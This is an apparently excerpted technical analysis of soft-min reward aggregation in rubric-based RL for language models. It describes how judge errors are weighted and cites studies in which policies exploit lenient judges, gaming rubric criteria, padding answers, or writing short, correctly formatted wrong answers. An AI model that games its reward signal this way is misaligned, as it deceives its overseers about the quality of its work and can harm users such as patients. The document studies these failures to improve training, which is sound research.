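With yes-or-no marks, the group's recorded pass rate $m$ determines both possible Z-scores:

$$Z_{\text{fail}} = -\sqrt{\frac{m}{1-m}}, \qquad Z_{\text{pass}} = +\sqrt{\frac{1-m}{m}}$$

Suppose that in a group of sixteen responses, fifteen pass one criterion and only one passes another. A failure scores −3.87 on the first criterion and −0.26 on the second. The policy is weaker on the second, yet if one response fails both, soft-min gives its failure on the first about six times the weight of its failure on the second at $k = 0.5$ and about 1,400 times the weight at $k = 2$.

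The lowest possible score in a group of size $G$ is $-\sqrt{G-1}$, which is −1.73 for a group of four, −2.65 for eight and −3.87 for sixteen. A larger group gives a better estimate of each criterion's pass rate, but it also lowers the score of a lone failure.

Ordinary GRPO has a similar tendency. *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) describes how, as accuracy rises, most advantages shrink towards zero while failures become rarer and get larger negative advantages. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that, in large groups, GRPO weights a small improvement in the pass rate by $1/\sigma$. That weight is 2 at a pass rate of 50% and 5.9 at both 3% and 97%, so dividing by $\sigma$ favours very hard tasks as much as very easy ones.

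Soft-min breaks that symmetry. Suppose a response has nine Z-scores of 0, and on the tenth criterion it is either the only one in the group to fail or the only one to pass:

| Tenth criterion | Plain mean | $k = 0.5$ | $k = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only failure (−3.87) | −0.39 | −0.93 | −2.72 |
| Only pass (+3.87) | +0.39 | +0.18 | +0.05 |

At $k = 2$, a policy gets very little credit when it finally meets a hard criterion, but one of the largest possible penalties when it fails once on a criterion it has mastered. This fits poorly with the method's aim of directing training towards neglected constraints.

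A measurement from RVPO's own runs supports the same conclusion. Montero and colleagues tracked one rubric position that was reproducibly the weakest in clean training of the 3-billion-parameter model. Its weight share, averaged over five seeds, was 1.01 under soft-min and 0.92 under hard-min. If the objective concentrated on the policy's weakest criterion, both figures should have been well above 1.

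Soft-min can still be useful. A response has a serious and easily corrected fault if it omits advice that fifteen others include, and penalising that fault heavily is reasonable if the judge marked it correctly.

### Rare failures are often errors

When the policy nearly always meets a criterion, a failing mark on it is often wrong. Suppose 970 of 1,000 responses meet a criterion, and the judge wrongly fails 5% of the responses that meet it and wrongly passes 10% of those that don't. On average, the judge fails 48.5 of the 970 responses that meet the criterion and 27 of the 30 that don't. So 48.5 of the 75.5 failing marks, or 64%, are errors.

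Writing $\rho^-$ for the false-fail rate and $\rho^+$ for the false-pass rate, the general formula is

$$P(\text{met} \mid \text{marked unmet}) = \frac{q\,\rho^-}{q\,\rho^- + (1-q)(1-\rho^+)}$$

The next table applies it to four criteria with the same judge. The last column uses the correlation formula above, with $1-\rho^+-\rho^-$ in place of $1-2p$.

| True pass rate | Recorded pass rate | Z-score of a failure | Failures that are errors | Variance that is signal |
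|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18.5% | −0.48 | 0.6% | 43% |
| 50% | 52.5% | −1.05 | 5% | 72% |
| 90% | 86.5% | −2.53 | 33% | 56% |
| 97% | 92.5% | −3.50 | 64% | 30% |

The third and fourth columns show that the judge is more likely to have made a mistake on failures with lower Z-scores. Soft-min therefore gives the most weight to the least reliable failure scores.

Training can make this worse. When a policy improves on a criterion from 50% to 97%, the share of failing verdicts that are wrong rises from 5% to 64%, although the judge has not changed. RVPO's medical schedule raises $k$ from 0.5 to 2 over the same period, so the weight on the lowest score increases as more criteria become nearly saturated. The size of this effect in the actual runs depends on how many criteria the policies mastered.

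These percentages depend heavily on the error rates, and a good judge may err much less than 5% of the time. Yazdani and colleagues had GPT-5.5 mark the same responses three times. Averaged over datasets and policies, a single mark was "unmet" in 1.6% of cases where the majority was "met", and "met" in 1.4% of cases where the majority was "unmet". If those were the true error rates, about a third of the recorded failures on a criterion with a 97% pass rate would still be errors. Repeated marking detects only inconsistency, so these rates exclude any mistake that the judge makes every time.

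Channels on which every response gets the same mark are especially exposed to judging errors. Yazdani and colleagues found that between 52% and 80% of criteria, depending on the dataset and the policy, got identical marks for every response in a group. If those marks are all passes, every response has a Z-score of zero on the channel, and a single false fail would give one of them the lowest possible score. When all sixteen responses meet a criterion, the chance of at least one false fail is $1 - 0.95^{16}$, or 56%, at a false-fail rate of 5%, and 23% at a rate of 1.6%.

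On hard criteria, the danger is false passes. When only 10% of responses meet a criterion, 49% of its recorded passes are false. A lone false pass scores +3.87, which a plain mean counts in full but soft-min gives almost no weight. Soft-min therefore gives some protection against random false passes on hard criteria, but it is more exposed than a plain mean to false fails on easy ones.

### Longer rubrics give the judge more chances to err

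If a response meets all $M$ criteria, the chance that the judge wrongly fails it on at least one is

$$1 - (1-\rho^-)^M$$

If a judge wrongly fails 5% of satisfied criteria and these errors are independent, a perfect response has a 23% chance of at least one false fail on a rubric with five criteria, 40% with ten and 58% with seventeen. Rubrics in RVPO's medical training range from five to seventeen criteria.

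Under a plain mean, the extra errors do little harm because each one affects only $1/M$ of the score, whereas under a minimum, one error is enough to set the whole score. Soft-min lies between the two, and the effect of each error shrinks slightly as the rubric gets longer. At $k = 2$, one channel at −3.87 with all the others at +1 gives an advantage of −3.07 with five criteria and −2.46 with seventeen. The chance of an error rises much faster with rubric length than its effect shrinks.

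Rules that make a single criterion decisive share the problem. Suppose that failing any one of three essential criteria set the reward to zero. With a 5% false-fail rate on each criterion, a response that meets all three would lose its entire reward 14% of the time. But the designers of such a rule could choose which criteria are decisive and pick ones that are easy to judge, whereas soft-min gives the most weight to whichever criterion has the lowest Z-score.

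This result depends heavily on the assumption that errors are independent. Judges often mark several criteria in one request to save time. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026), for example, puts up to four in each. A judge that misreads a response may then get several criteria wrong together. In the extreme case, 5% of requests go wrong, and every criterion in them is misjudged. Marking a perfect response on seventeen criteria takes five requests, so its chance of any false fail is 23% instead of 58%. Fewer responses would have false fails, but those that did would usually have several, and a perfect response with four false fails looks much more like a bad one than it would with only one.

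### A noisy minimum is biased downward

Judging errors also lower the hard-min score on average, because the lowest of several noisy scores tends to be one with a negative error. Suppose ten channels each have a true score of 0 and independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. Their mean is still 0 on average, but their minimum averages −1.54, so hard-min scores the response as if it had a seriously weak criterion when it has none. With seventeen channels, the minimum averages −1.79.

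The size of the effect for soft-min follows from the variance approximation, $A \approx \mu_Z - \frac{k}{2}\sigma_Z^2$. Let $S_j$ be the average Z-score that a response would get on channel $j$ if the judge marked it many times. One particular marking gives $Z_j = S_j + \varepsilon_j$, where the deviation $\varepsilon_j$ averages zero and has variance $v_j$. The noise leaves the average of $\mu_Z$ unchanged, but it increases the variance across channels. If the deviations are independent and $\bar{v}$ is the mean of the $v_j$, then

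$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma_Z^2] = \sigma_S^2 + \left(1 - \frac{1}{M}\right)\bar{v}$$

The factor $1 - 1/M$ appears because part of the noise moves all the channels' mean, and that part, with variance $\bar{v}/M$, does not count as spread. Soft-min therefore subtracts an additional

$$\frac{k}{2}\left(1 - \frac{1}{M}\right)\bar{v}$$

from the expected advantage. With ten channels and $\bar{v} = 0.5$, this penalty is 0.11 at $k = 0.5$ and 0.45 at $k = 2$.

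The formula relies on the same approximation, so it is unreliable when a lone failure gives a Z-score of −3.87. The direction of the bias does not depend on the formula, because soft-min is a concave function of the Z-scores. By Jensen's inequality, its average over noisy Z-scores is never higher than its value at the average Z-scores.

If the noise variance is the same for every response to a prompt, the bias lowers all their scores by the same amount and does not change their ranking on average. The noise still makes individual responses' advantages too high or too low, so the gradient is less precise and training needs more samples to make the same progress.

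Rad and colleagues support this account for a single yes-or-no reward. In their model, noise changes how fast the policy learns but not what it eventually learns, as long as $J$ is above zero. When $J$ is negative, the policy learns the wrong behaviour. They confirmed this reversal by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to write Python with artificially corrupted rewards. Their model also predicts that false fails mainly slow the last stage of learning. The probability of a bad response eventually shrinks in proportion to $1/t^2$ without false fails, where $t$ is training time, but only in proportion to $1/t$ with any false fails, because correct responses keep producing variation in the rewards even when almost no errors remain.

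Part of this carries over to soft-min. When two responses differ only in whether they meet one criterion, and $J$ is positive on that criterion's channel, the response that meets the criterion passes it more often. Soft-min never falls when one score rises, so that response also has the higher expected advantage. The argument fails for responses that trade one criterion against another, or that differ in how consistently the judge marks them.

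The bias begins to steer the policy when the judge scores some responses more consistently than others. One response to the man with chest pain may say "Call an ambulance if the pain comes on while you are resting." Another may put the same advice in a long paragraph about how angina changes, so that the judge finds it on some readings and misses it on others. Suppose such differences make the noise variance average 0.1 for the first response and 0.5 for the second. With ten channels at $k = 2$, the penalties are 0.09 and 0.45, so the first response scores 0.36 higher even if both have the same average Z-scores.

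Over many updates, this favours responses that the judge marks the same way each time. That may be partly welcome, since explicit advice is also easier for patients to follow. But nobody wrote this preference into the rubric, and it could also favour formulaic text that repeats the criteria's wording. A small version of the effect arises even when error rates are constant. For example, a failing response with a 10% chance of a false pass has a noisier mark than a passing response with a 5% chance of a false fail. Montero and colleagues tested only errors that were independent across responses, so the size of the steering effect in RVPO is unknown.

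Systematic error steers the policy more directly, because it changes the average marks as well as their variance. If the judge always misses the last line, the policy can learn to put the ambulance advice earlier, which does no harm. But it does harm if the policy learns to write "emergency" in place of the advice because the judge accepts it. Suppose one response omits the advice, the other fifteen include it, and the first response is otherwise as good as the best response in the table. Fooling the judge raises its advantage from −2.72 to +0.75 at $k = 2$, just as adding the advice would. This gain is about nine times the 0.39 it would get under a plain mean, so soft-min gives the policy a stronger incentive to fool the judge on the lowest channel.

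This kind of error can grow with training. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, one judge came from the same model family as the training judge. Before rubric training, it passed responses on 27.5% of the physician-written criteria where a second judge failed them. After training, it did so on 44% to 46%. That training used a weighted sum, so the problem can occur without soft-min.

A more sophisticated way of combining marks may not detect such errors either. Yazdani and colleagues propose a method that learns how informative each criterion is. When they added random errors to 30% of the criteria, it stayed closer to the clean advantages than a plain count did in all 19 settings. When they instead gave undeserved passes to longer responses, it did worse than the plain count in all 19, though by only 1.2 points on average. Comparing criteria can reveal one that is out of line with the rest,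 but an error that follows length may affect all of them in the same direction.

### What whitening and clipping change

RVPO next normalises the advantages across the batch, a step known as whitening. A batch in the medical runs has 1,536 responses, so a single false fail barely moves its mean or standard deviation. Whitening also preserves the order of the responses, so the best response to the man with chest pain remains below the one that meets only criterion 3.

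Frequent errors do change the scale. Suppose the correct advantages have a standard deviation of 0.6, and a false fail lowers the advantage of one in twenty responses, chosen at random, by 3.47. The standard deviation of the batch rises to 0.97, so whitening shrinks the differences between correctly marked responses by 38%, which weakens their training signal.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the same distortion in a group of four responses. The prompt asked for a brief, practical tip. A reward model gave 8 to a concise, helpful answer and 20 to a verbose one full of buzzwords. The high score raised the group's mean to 9, so the helpful answer got an advantage of −0.15 and the verbose one got +1.66. A minimum would not have selected this undeserved high score, but normalisation spread its effect to the other responses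 in the same way.

Clipping acts later, on the policy's probabilities. Liu and colleagues use essentially the same update as RVPO, which compares the probability of each token (a word or part of a word) before and after the change. If the advantage is negative, the update stops lowering a token's probability once it has fallen by a set fraction. This limits how far one batch can move the policy, but it does not reduce the advantage. Until the limit applies, a response with an advantage of −2 counts twice as much in the update as one with an advantage of −1. If the algorithm takes only one step per batch, the two probabilities are still equal when it computes the gradient, so clipping has no effect.

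Neither operation detects the incorrect mark, so the best response still receives a negative advantage, which makes even the overlooked sentence about the ambulance less likely.

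## How often rubric judges err, and how policies exploit the errors

The calculations so far assumed that a judge wrongly fails 5% of met criteria and wrongly passes 10% of unmet ones. RVPO's judge, gpt-4o-mini, seems to err considerably more often.

### Errors measured against stronger judges

Mahmoud and colleagues had candidate judges mark a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's responses to 1,000 medical and 1,000 science prompts. They compared the marks with the majority vote of a reference panel made up of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. All figures are percentages:

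| Judge | False passes: medicine | False passes: science | False fails: medicine | False fails: science | Agreement: medicine | Agreement: science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.4 | 4.1 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 92.6 | 93.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8 | 5.5 | 3.2 | 2.4 | 92.1 | 92.1 |
| gpt-4o-mini | 10.3 | 19.8 | 6.8 | 4.4 | 82.9 | 75.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1 | 31.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 61.9 | 67.5 |

For each subject, the three figures in a row add up to 100, so the false passes and false fails are shares of all marks. The false-pass and false-fail rates defined earlier are instead shares of the unmet and met criteria, respectively.

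Converting them to error rates requires the share of criteria that the responses met. According to the panel, the untrained model met 25% to 30% of the medical criteria and about 30% of the science criteria. From this, gpt-4o-mini wrongly passes about 14% of unmet medical criteria and wrongly fails about 25% of met ones. In science, the rates are about 28% and 15%. For GPT-OSS-120B, they are about 7% and 12% in medicine and about 8% each in science. These are rough estimates because the pass rates come from different prompts and weight each criterion by its importance.

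Gupta and Joshi cite the same shares as evidence that rubric judges "fail mostly by accepting", which is true of the number of errors. But in medicine, gpt-4o-mini was more likely to misjudge a met criterion than an unmet one, and it made more false passes only because far more criteria were unmet. So the claim that judges are lenient doesn't justify dismissing false fails.

The effect of false fails on soft-min depends on which criteria they fall on. They do the most damage on criteria that nearly every response meets, and Mahmoud and colleagues don't break down their figures by pass rate. Judges may err less on these criteria. Gupta and Joshi mention a verifier that, without reference answers, rejected 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems but only 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. On a criterion that 97% of responses meet, about 90% of recorded failures would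 be wrong at a false-fail rate of 25%, and about 18% at a rate of 0.6%. The false-fail rate for such rubric criteria could be anywhere in that range.

The panel can be wrong too. Mahmoud and colleagues compared it with medical and science experts using macro-F1, an accuracy measure that counts passes and fails equally and has a maximum of 100. Panel members scored 79 to 81. GPT-OSS-120B, the strong judge, scored about the same at 80, and gpt-4o-mini, the weak judge, was four to six points behind the panel, with 76 in medicine and 75 in science. Yet each panel member agreed with the majority of the other two on 95% to 97% of marks. Some of gpt-4o-mini's apparent errors may therefore be cases where the panel members agree on a mark that experts would reject. This comparison is loose because the expert labels covered other prompts and older models' responses.

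### Which criteria judges get wrong

The best evidence on types of criteria comes from outputs longer than medical answers. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi et al., 2026) introduces RuVerBench, a benchmark of 2,458 human verdicts on whether an output meets a single criterion. The outputs are research reports averaging about 7,000 tokens and coding-agent logs averaging about 49,000. Two groups of annotators labelled every item separately and agreed on 90.4% of them, and the researchers settled the rest.

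Peng and colleagues tested 18 judges and scored them by balanced accuracy, the average of two shares: met criteria marked as met and unmet criteria marked as unmet. Guessing scores 50%. Three of the judges did as follows:

| Kind of criterion | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | GPT-5.4 | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research: format | 95.6 | 95.1 | 93.9 |
| Research: numbers and dates | 93.8 | 93.3 | 89.2 |
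| Research: reasoning | 95.7 | 86.4 | 84.6 |
| Research: facts | 93.8 | 91.0 | 88.0 |
| Coding: requested outcome | 84.7 | 86.4 | 84.9 |
| Coding: planning | 83.7 | 92.6 | 74.4 |
| Coding: use of tools | 90.3 | 89.7 | 73.6 |
| Coding: system and project rules | 87.3 | 88.9 | 75.6 |

Format criteria were easy for almost every judge. Reasoning and factual criteria were harder, and weaker judges did worst when they had to track tool calls or rules through a long log. RuVerBench does not include gpt-4o-mini, but the estimates above would give it a balanced accuracy of about 80% in medicine and 79% in science.

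The same judge can be lenient in one field and strict in another. GPT-5.4 was strict on coding logs, where it often treated optional steps as required, but it accepted partial reasoning in research reports. Claude Opus 4.7 was lenient on coding logs and strict on research reports. Peng and colleagues found that judges erred mainly by accepting partial evidence as full satisfaction or by adding requirements that the criterion does not contain. Adding requirements produces false fails. A judge might fail a response on criterion 1 of the chest-pain rubric because it describes reduced blood flow to the heart without using the word "angina".

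A judge's score also depends on how the pipeline prompts it. When told to accept a criterion only if it was explicitly and completely satisfied, the small Qwen3.5-27B gained 11.8 points on coding logs, while the stronger Kimi K2.6 lost 9.2. Asking for four or five verdicts in one request lowered every tested judge's score on coding logs, often by more than ten points, but had small and mixed effects on research reports. Mahmoud and colleagues put a whole rubric into each request. On expert-labelled medical answers, grading each criterion separately changed agreement by less than 1.5 points, so batching probably does little harm when the answers are short.

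RuVerBench probably overestimates judges' accuracy, because Peng and colleagues removed ambiguous criteria and those that combine several independent conditions. Gupta and Joshi report less favourable results from RubricEval, a benchmark of criteria for chat responses. On the harder half of its disputed items, 18 judges had balanced accuracies between 56% and 85%.

Judges can also let one criterion affect their verdict on another. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested eight judges on 624 pairs of a claim and a cited source. Each judge decided separately whether the source was relevant to the claim and whether it supported it. One claim described a Taylor series as a finite sum but cited a calculus textbook that defines it as an infinite one, so the source was relevant but contradicted the claim. The judges used in producing the reference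 labels disagreed about relevance most often in cases like this.

Leung and colleagues report that 79.3% of the sources were relevant, and they give each judge's kappa and F1 score (which combines false passes and false fails). These figures imply that all eight judges were too strict about relevance, wrongly failing from 14% of relevant sources (GPT-5-mini) to 46% (Claude Sonnet 4.6). They also imply that Sonnet wrongly passed only about 1% of irrelevant sources.

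A judge that strict would not produce the extreme scores described earlier. If every response in a group met a criterion and the judge failed 46% of them, each failure would have a Z-score of about −1.1, compared with −3.87 for a lone failure in a group of sixteen. The channel would still be pure noise, but no single error would dominate the soft-min, so individual errors do the most damage when the judge rarely errs.

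### Errors that the policy learns to exploit

All of these error rates come from fixed sets of responses, but during training the policy can learn what the judge accepts. To measure this, Mahmoud and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with GRPO on a weighted mean of the marks, with gpt-4o-mini as the judge in some runs and GPT-OSS-120B in others. Every 25 steps they had the policy answer the same 300 test prompts and looked at the criteria that the training judge now passed but had failed 25 steps before. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits that all three panel members reject:

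$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum_c w_c\, n_c\, u_c}{\sum_c w_c\, n_c}$$

The sum runs over every criterion $c$ of every test prompt. The weight $w_c$ comes from the rubric, $n_c$ is 1 if the credit is new, and $u_c$ is 1 if the panel unanimously rejects the credit.

With gpt-4o-mini as the judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. The rate also rose by about 25 points for Qwen2.5 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters trained on the medical prompts with gpt-4o-mini. Each configuration was trained only once, but the similar results across model sizes make chance an unlikely explanation.

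Random judge errors can produce a high exploitation rate even if the policy hasn't learned to exploit them. A judge that errs at random will pass some unmet criteria that it failed 25 steps earlier, and these passes count as new, incorrect credits. As real improvement slows, they make up a larger share of the new credits. But random errors would not make the training reward keep rising after the panel's reward had stopped. With gpt-4o-mini as the judge, the training reward in medicine rose until about the end, while the panel's reward rose from 0.246 to 0.379 by step 250 and fell to 0.360 by step 450. This suggests that the policy had learned to exploit systematic errors.

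HealthBench scores moved the same way. With gpt-4o-mini as the judge, they peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450. With GPT-OSS-120B, they reached 0.319 at step 350 and ended at 0.316.

This decline is much smaller than the one Montero and colleagues saw when training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with the same judge and a weighted mean. Their single run fell from 0.221 to 0.102 within 300 steps. The two studies used different prompts and training settings, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that exploitation of gpt-4o-mini's errors does not fully explain the late collapses in the RVPO experiments.

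Mahmoud and colleagues then had GPT-5.4 explain each of 53,447 incorrect credits, and sorted the explanations into three failure modes. The examples here apply them to the man with chest pain:

| Failure mode | Share of incorrect credits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The judge accepts part of a criterion with several parts | 36.0% | The response asks about smoking but not about blood pressure or diabetes, and passes criterion 6 |
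| The judge treats something implied as if the response had stated it | 34.6% | The response warns that chest pain at rest can mean a heart attack, never mentions an ambulance, and passes criterion 3 |
| The judge accepts a related idea in place of the required one | 29.4% | The response says that the doctor will "run some heart tests", never mentions an electrocardiogram, and passes criterion 7 |

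The most common error, at 32.9%, was overlooking one of several required conditions, even though the judges had instructions to pass a criterion only if the response met every part. RuVerBench excludes such multi-part criteria.

GPT-OSS-120B gave about a seventh as many incorrect credits as gpt-4o-mini, but the types of error occurred in nearly the same proportions for both judges. During training, the policies produced more and more responses that nearly met a criterion, and the judges were bad at distinguishing these from responses that met it. The policies apparently did not repeat a single trick, since the proportions of error types hardly changed during training.

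Exploits vary in how easily a policy finds them. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers gave judges eight artificial biases. Policies exploited six of them, after 68 to 478 steps, and never found the other two. Biases less related to the task took longer to exploit. By that pattern, the three failure modes should be easy to find, since a policy can run into them just by trying to answer the question.

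False fails can also change what a policy does. Gupta and Joshi describe a case in which a checker rejected answers in English and the policy started answering in Chinese. In rubric training, a policy might similarly start repeating the wording of the likely criteria.

### Which way soft-min pushes

Soft-min could make exploitation harder, because a policy cannot get a high score by fooling the judge on one criterion while scoring low on the others. Suppose a response fails four criteria out of ten, and half of the group passes each criterion, so that a pass scores +1 and a failure −1. Under a plain mean, each failure that the judge is fooled into passing adds 0.20 to the advantage. Under soft-min at $k = 2$, the first adds 0.14, the second 0.19, the third 0.31 and the last 0.93. These figures ignore the slight change in the group's pass rate. Fooling the judge once therefore gains less than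 it would under averaging when a response has many weaknesses, but far more when only one is left.

The effect also depends on how many other responses already use the exploit. Suppose that no response in a group of sixteen really meets a certain criterion, some fool the judge on it, and all have a Z-score of 0 on the other nine. The next table shows the gap in advantage between a response that fools the judge and one that does not:

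| Responses that fool the judge | Plain mean | Soft-min, $k = 0.5$ | Soft-min, $k = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 16 | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| 8 of 16 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| 15 of 16 | 0.41 | 0.96 | 2.74 |

At $k = 2$, the first response to use an exploit gets less than a quarter of the benefit it would get under a plain mean. Once fifteen of the sixteen responses use the exploit, the remaining one is penalised nearly seven times as heavily as under a plain mean. Soft-min therefore slows the spread of a new exploit, but pushes the policy towards the exploit more strongly once it is common. RVPO's schedule raises $k$ during training. The low $k$ early on weakens the first effect when the policy has the most time left to develop an exploit, and the high $k$ at the end strengthens the second. Soft-min slows the discovery of good behaviour on hard criteria in the same way as it slows the spread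 of a new exploit.

Whether the policy improves or cheats depends on which is easier. It may be hard for a small model to work out when chest pain is an emergency but easy to mention heart attacks in a way that the judge mistakes for advice to call an ambulance. Gupta and Joshi report that in Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiments, the loss of accuracy was proportional to the advantage from the exploitable feature multiplied by how often the policy initially produced it. Accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6% when the judge always passed answers containing "python", but the policy did not exploit a feature that worked only half the time. Soft-min changes the advantage from the feature. It should be most dangerous where a criterion's failures have very low Z-scores and the policy already produces the exploitable feature occasionally.

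A false pass also hides a weakness. If one response omits the ambulance advice and the judge passes it along with the fifteen that include it, all sixteen get a Z-score of 0 on criterion 3. Soft-min then can't penalize the omission, however high $k$ is. The same happens on a larger scale when a judge is so lenient on a criterion that it passes every response. A policy that learns to exploit a criterion moves it towards that state. Soft-min is supposed to find and correct neglected requirements, so a lenient judge can undermine it as much as a strict one, without producing the low scores that might alert somebody to the problem.

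It is unclear whether false fails or exploitable false passes matter more. False fails distort individual updates, and the damage depends on how often they fall on nearly saturated criteria, which none of these studies measured. If they are random, they mostly add noise. Exploitable false passes accumulate because training makes the responses that earn them more common. Gupta and Joshi conclude that these false passes lead to plateaus and collapse more than any other error does, but most of their evidence comes from training with a single reward. Soft-min penalizes lone failures heavily, which could make false fails relatively more important.

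### What happened when researchers changed the aggregation

None of these studies measured exploitation under soft-min. Mahmoud and colleagues used a weighted mean throughout, and the other two compared weighted sums with methods that only partly resemble soft-min.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* comes closest, because it kept the criteria the same and changed only how they were combined. Training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on a weighted sum raised its score on HealthBench's detailed criteria from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on a separate set of criteria, which physicians wrote to check whether the response gets the main decision right. When told only "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, including one that the referral should not be buried in text.

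Cutting the answers by 42% made no difference to the second score, so length was not the main cause. But the policy regained a third of the loss when the researchers put the same criteria into all-or-nothing groups, and nearly 40% when they graded the whole checklist at once. Their full method, ProRubric, rewrites each group as a single requirement with a clause that cancels credit if the response does something harmful, such as delaying urgent care. It reached 36.8, still far below the untrained model.

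The researchers also measured the incentives directly, by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recording the change in reward, in points:

| Edit | Weighted sum | Grouped criteria | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a specific item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Add a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Remove the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |

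Paraphrasing an answer changed each reward by about one point, so differences of that size mean little. Grouping removed the large reward for inserting a medical term, which supports the idea that limiting compensation between criteria makes easy exploits less rewarding. But it did not increase the penalty for removing the key advice, probably because many groups had already failed on another criterion, so a further failure did not lower their score. Soft-min also penalizes this omission little when most responses omit the advice, because their Z-scores are then close to zero.

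As in the FizzBuzz experiment, a policy can neglect a hard objective even when every mark is correct. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematics with equally weighted rewards for a correct answer, the right format and a suitable length. Between steps 35 and 40 of one run, the total reward rose from 1.45 to 1.97 while accuracy fell from 26% to 9%, because the policy had learned to write short, correctly formatted wrong answers. Yuan and colleagues call this "aggregation-induced reward hacking", which is the same failure as constraint neglect.

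The proposed remedy, Adaptive Multi-Reward Projection (AMRP), changes the reward weights during training. A reward gets more weight if its average is lower than the others', its scores vary widely relative to their average, or it has stopped improving. Qwen3-4B's average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks was 55.9% before training, 37.5% after training with equal weights, and 60.7% after training with AMRP. The policy followed the required format less often (70% compared with 94%), so part of the gain came from doing worse on an easier objective.

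AMRP is less sensitive than soft-min to a single wrong mark because it uses averages over many batches. A persistently bad judge would still distort its weights. A judge that is too strict lowers a channel's average, random errors add variation, and a channel that is mostly noise never improves. All three signals could increase the channel's weight. The mathematics experiments could not reveal this problem because programs computed the rewards.

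Even with a better judge and a better way of combining marks, the policy can still exploit gaps in the rubric. In medicine, the panel compared a policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B to the untrained model. It preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it judged without one. Mahmoud and colleagues found that 90.2% of the rubric weight in their data went to criteria that reward including something, and only 8.6% to criteria about avoiding errors or undesirable content. After training, responses were nearly three times as long, and the policy met many more of the inclusion criteria but slightly fewer of the avoidance criteria (49.6%, down from 51.6%). Soft-min might have put more pressure on the avoidance criteria, because it can give a low-scoring channel a large weight whatever its share of the rubric. However, it can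 do this only for faults that the rubric names and the judge notices.

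## What happened when a reward channel was deliberately corrupted

The October revision of the RVPO paper has the most direct test of soft-min under judging errors. Montero and colleagues added errors to one reward channel during training and recorded how much weight each objective gave that channel.

The channel was a fixed position in the rubric, such as the fourth criterion. Every prompt has its own rubric, so the requirement in that position changes from prompt to prompt. They chose the position that was reproducibly the weakest when they trained the 3-billion-parameter model on medical prompts without added errors. They then trained with GDPO, soft-min (with $k$ rising from 0.5 to 2) and hard-min, using five seeds for each method and condition. There were three kinds of corruption:

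- Random flips at 25% reversed each mark on the channel with a probability of 25%.
- Random flips at 50% turned each mark into a coin toss.
- A "harsh judge" turned each pass into a fail with a probability of 25% and left the fails alone.

The table shows the channel's weight share, with the standard deviation across seeds:

| Condition | GDPO | Soft-min | Hard-min |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added errors | 1 | 1.009 ± 0.003 | 0.922 ± 0.021 |
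| Random flips, 25% | 1 | 1.122 ± 0.008 | 1.703 ± 0.034 |
| Random flips, 50% | 1 | 1.194 ± 0.010 | 2.095 ± 0.042 |
| Harsh judge, 25% | 1 | 1.060 ± 0.010 | 1.174 ± 0.024 |

When half the marks were flipped, they contained no information about the response, yet hard-min gave the channel more than twice an equal share of the weight and soft-min gave it 19% more than an equal share. Montero and colleagues acknowledge that neither objective identifies the channel as unreliable, but emphasise that soft-min gives it less weight than hard-min does. However, soft-min is meant to replace the plain mean, and it gives noise more weight than the plain mean does.

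### Why noise got more weight than weakness

Before the corruption, the policy's weakest channel had less than an equal share under hard-min because, as explained earlier, failures on hard criteria have Z-scores close to 0. Coin-toss marks bring the channel's recorded pass rate to about half, whatever the true rate. About half of the responses then fail with a Z-score near −1. This is often their lowest score, because on many of the other channels all the responses in a group often get identical marks, which give Z-scores of 0.

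An invented rubric of ten criteria shows the effect. Suppose 12.5% of responses meet the target criterion, 80%, 70%, 60%, 40% and 30% meet five others, and the remaining four criteria get the same mark for every response. If marks on different criteria are independent, the target is the lowest channel for 3.5% of responses, which gives it a weight share of 0.35 under hard-min. Flipping 25% of the target's marks raises its share to 0.92, and flipping 50% raises it to 1.68. The sizes of these shares depend on the invented pass rates, but their order matches the experiment.

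A harsh judge has few passes to remove on a hard criterion, so the share barely changes in this example (0.35 to 0.37). If all responses meet the target criterion, none scores low on it when the judge makes no errors. A harsh judge fails a quarter of them, which gives those responses a score of −1.73, and the share becomes 2.0. The rise from 0.922 to 1.174 in the experiment therefore probably comes from prompts where the chosen position happened to hold an easy criterion.

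### Weight share does not measure harm

Noise still affects GDPO, even though its share is exactly 1. Suppose a response has Z-scores of 0 on nine channels and the tenth is a coin toss between −1 and +1. The toss changes the response's advantage by 0.20 under GDPO's plain mean, 0.21 under soft-min at $k = 0.5$, 0.29 under soft-min at $k = 2$ and 1.00 under hard-min. On this measure, soft-min at the start of its schedule is barely worse than GDPO.

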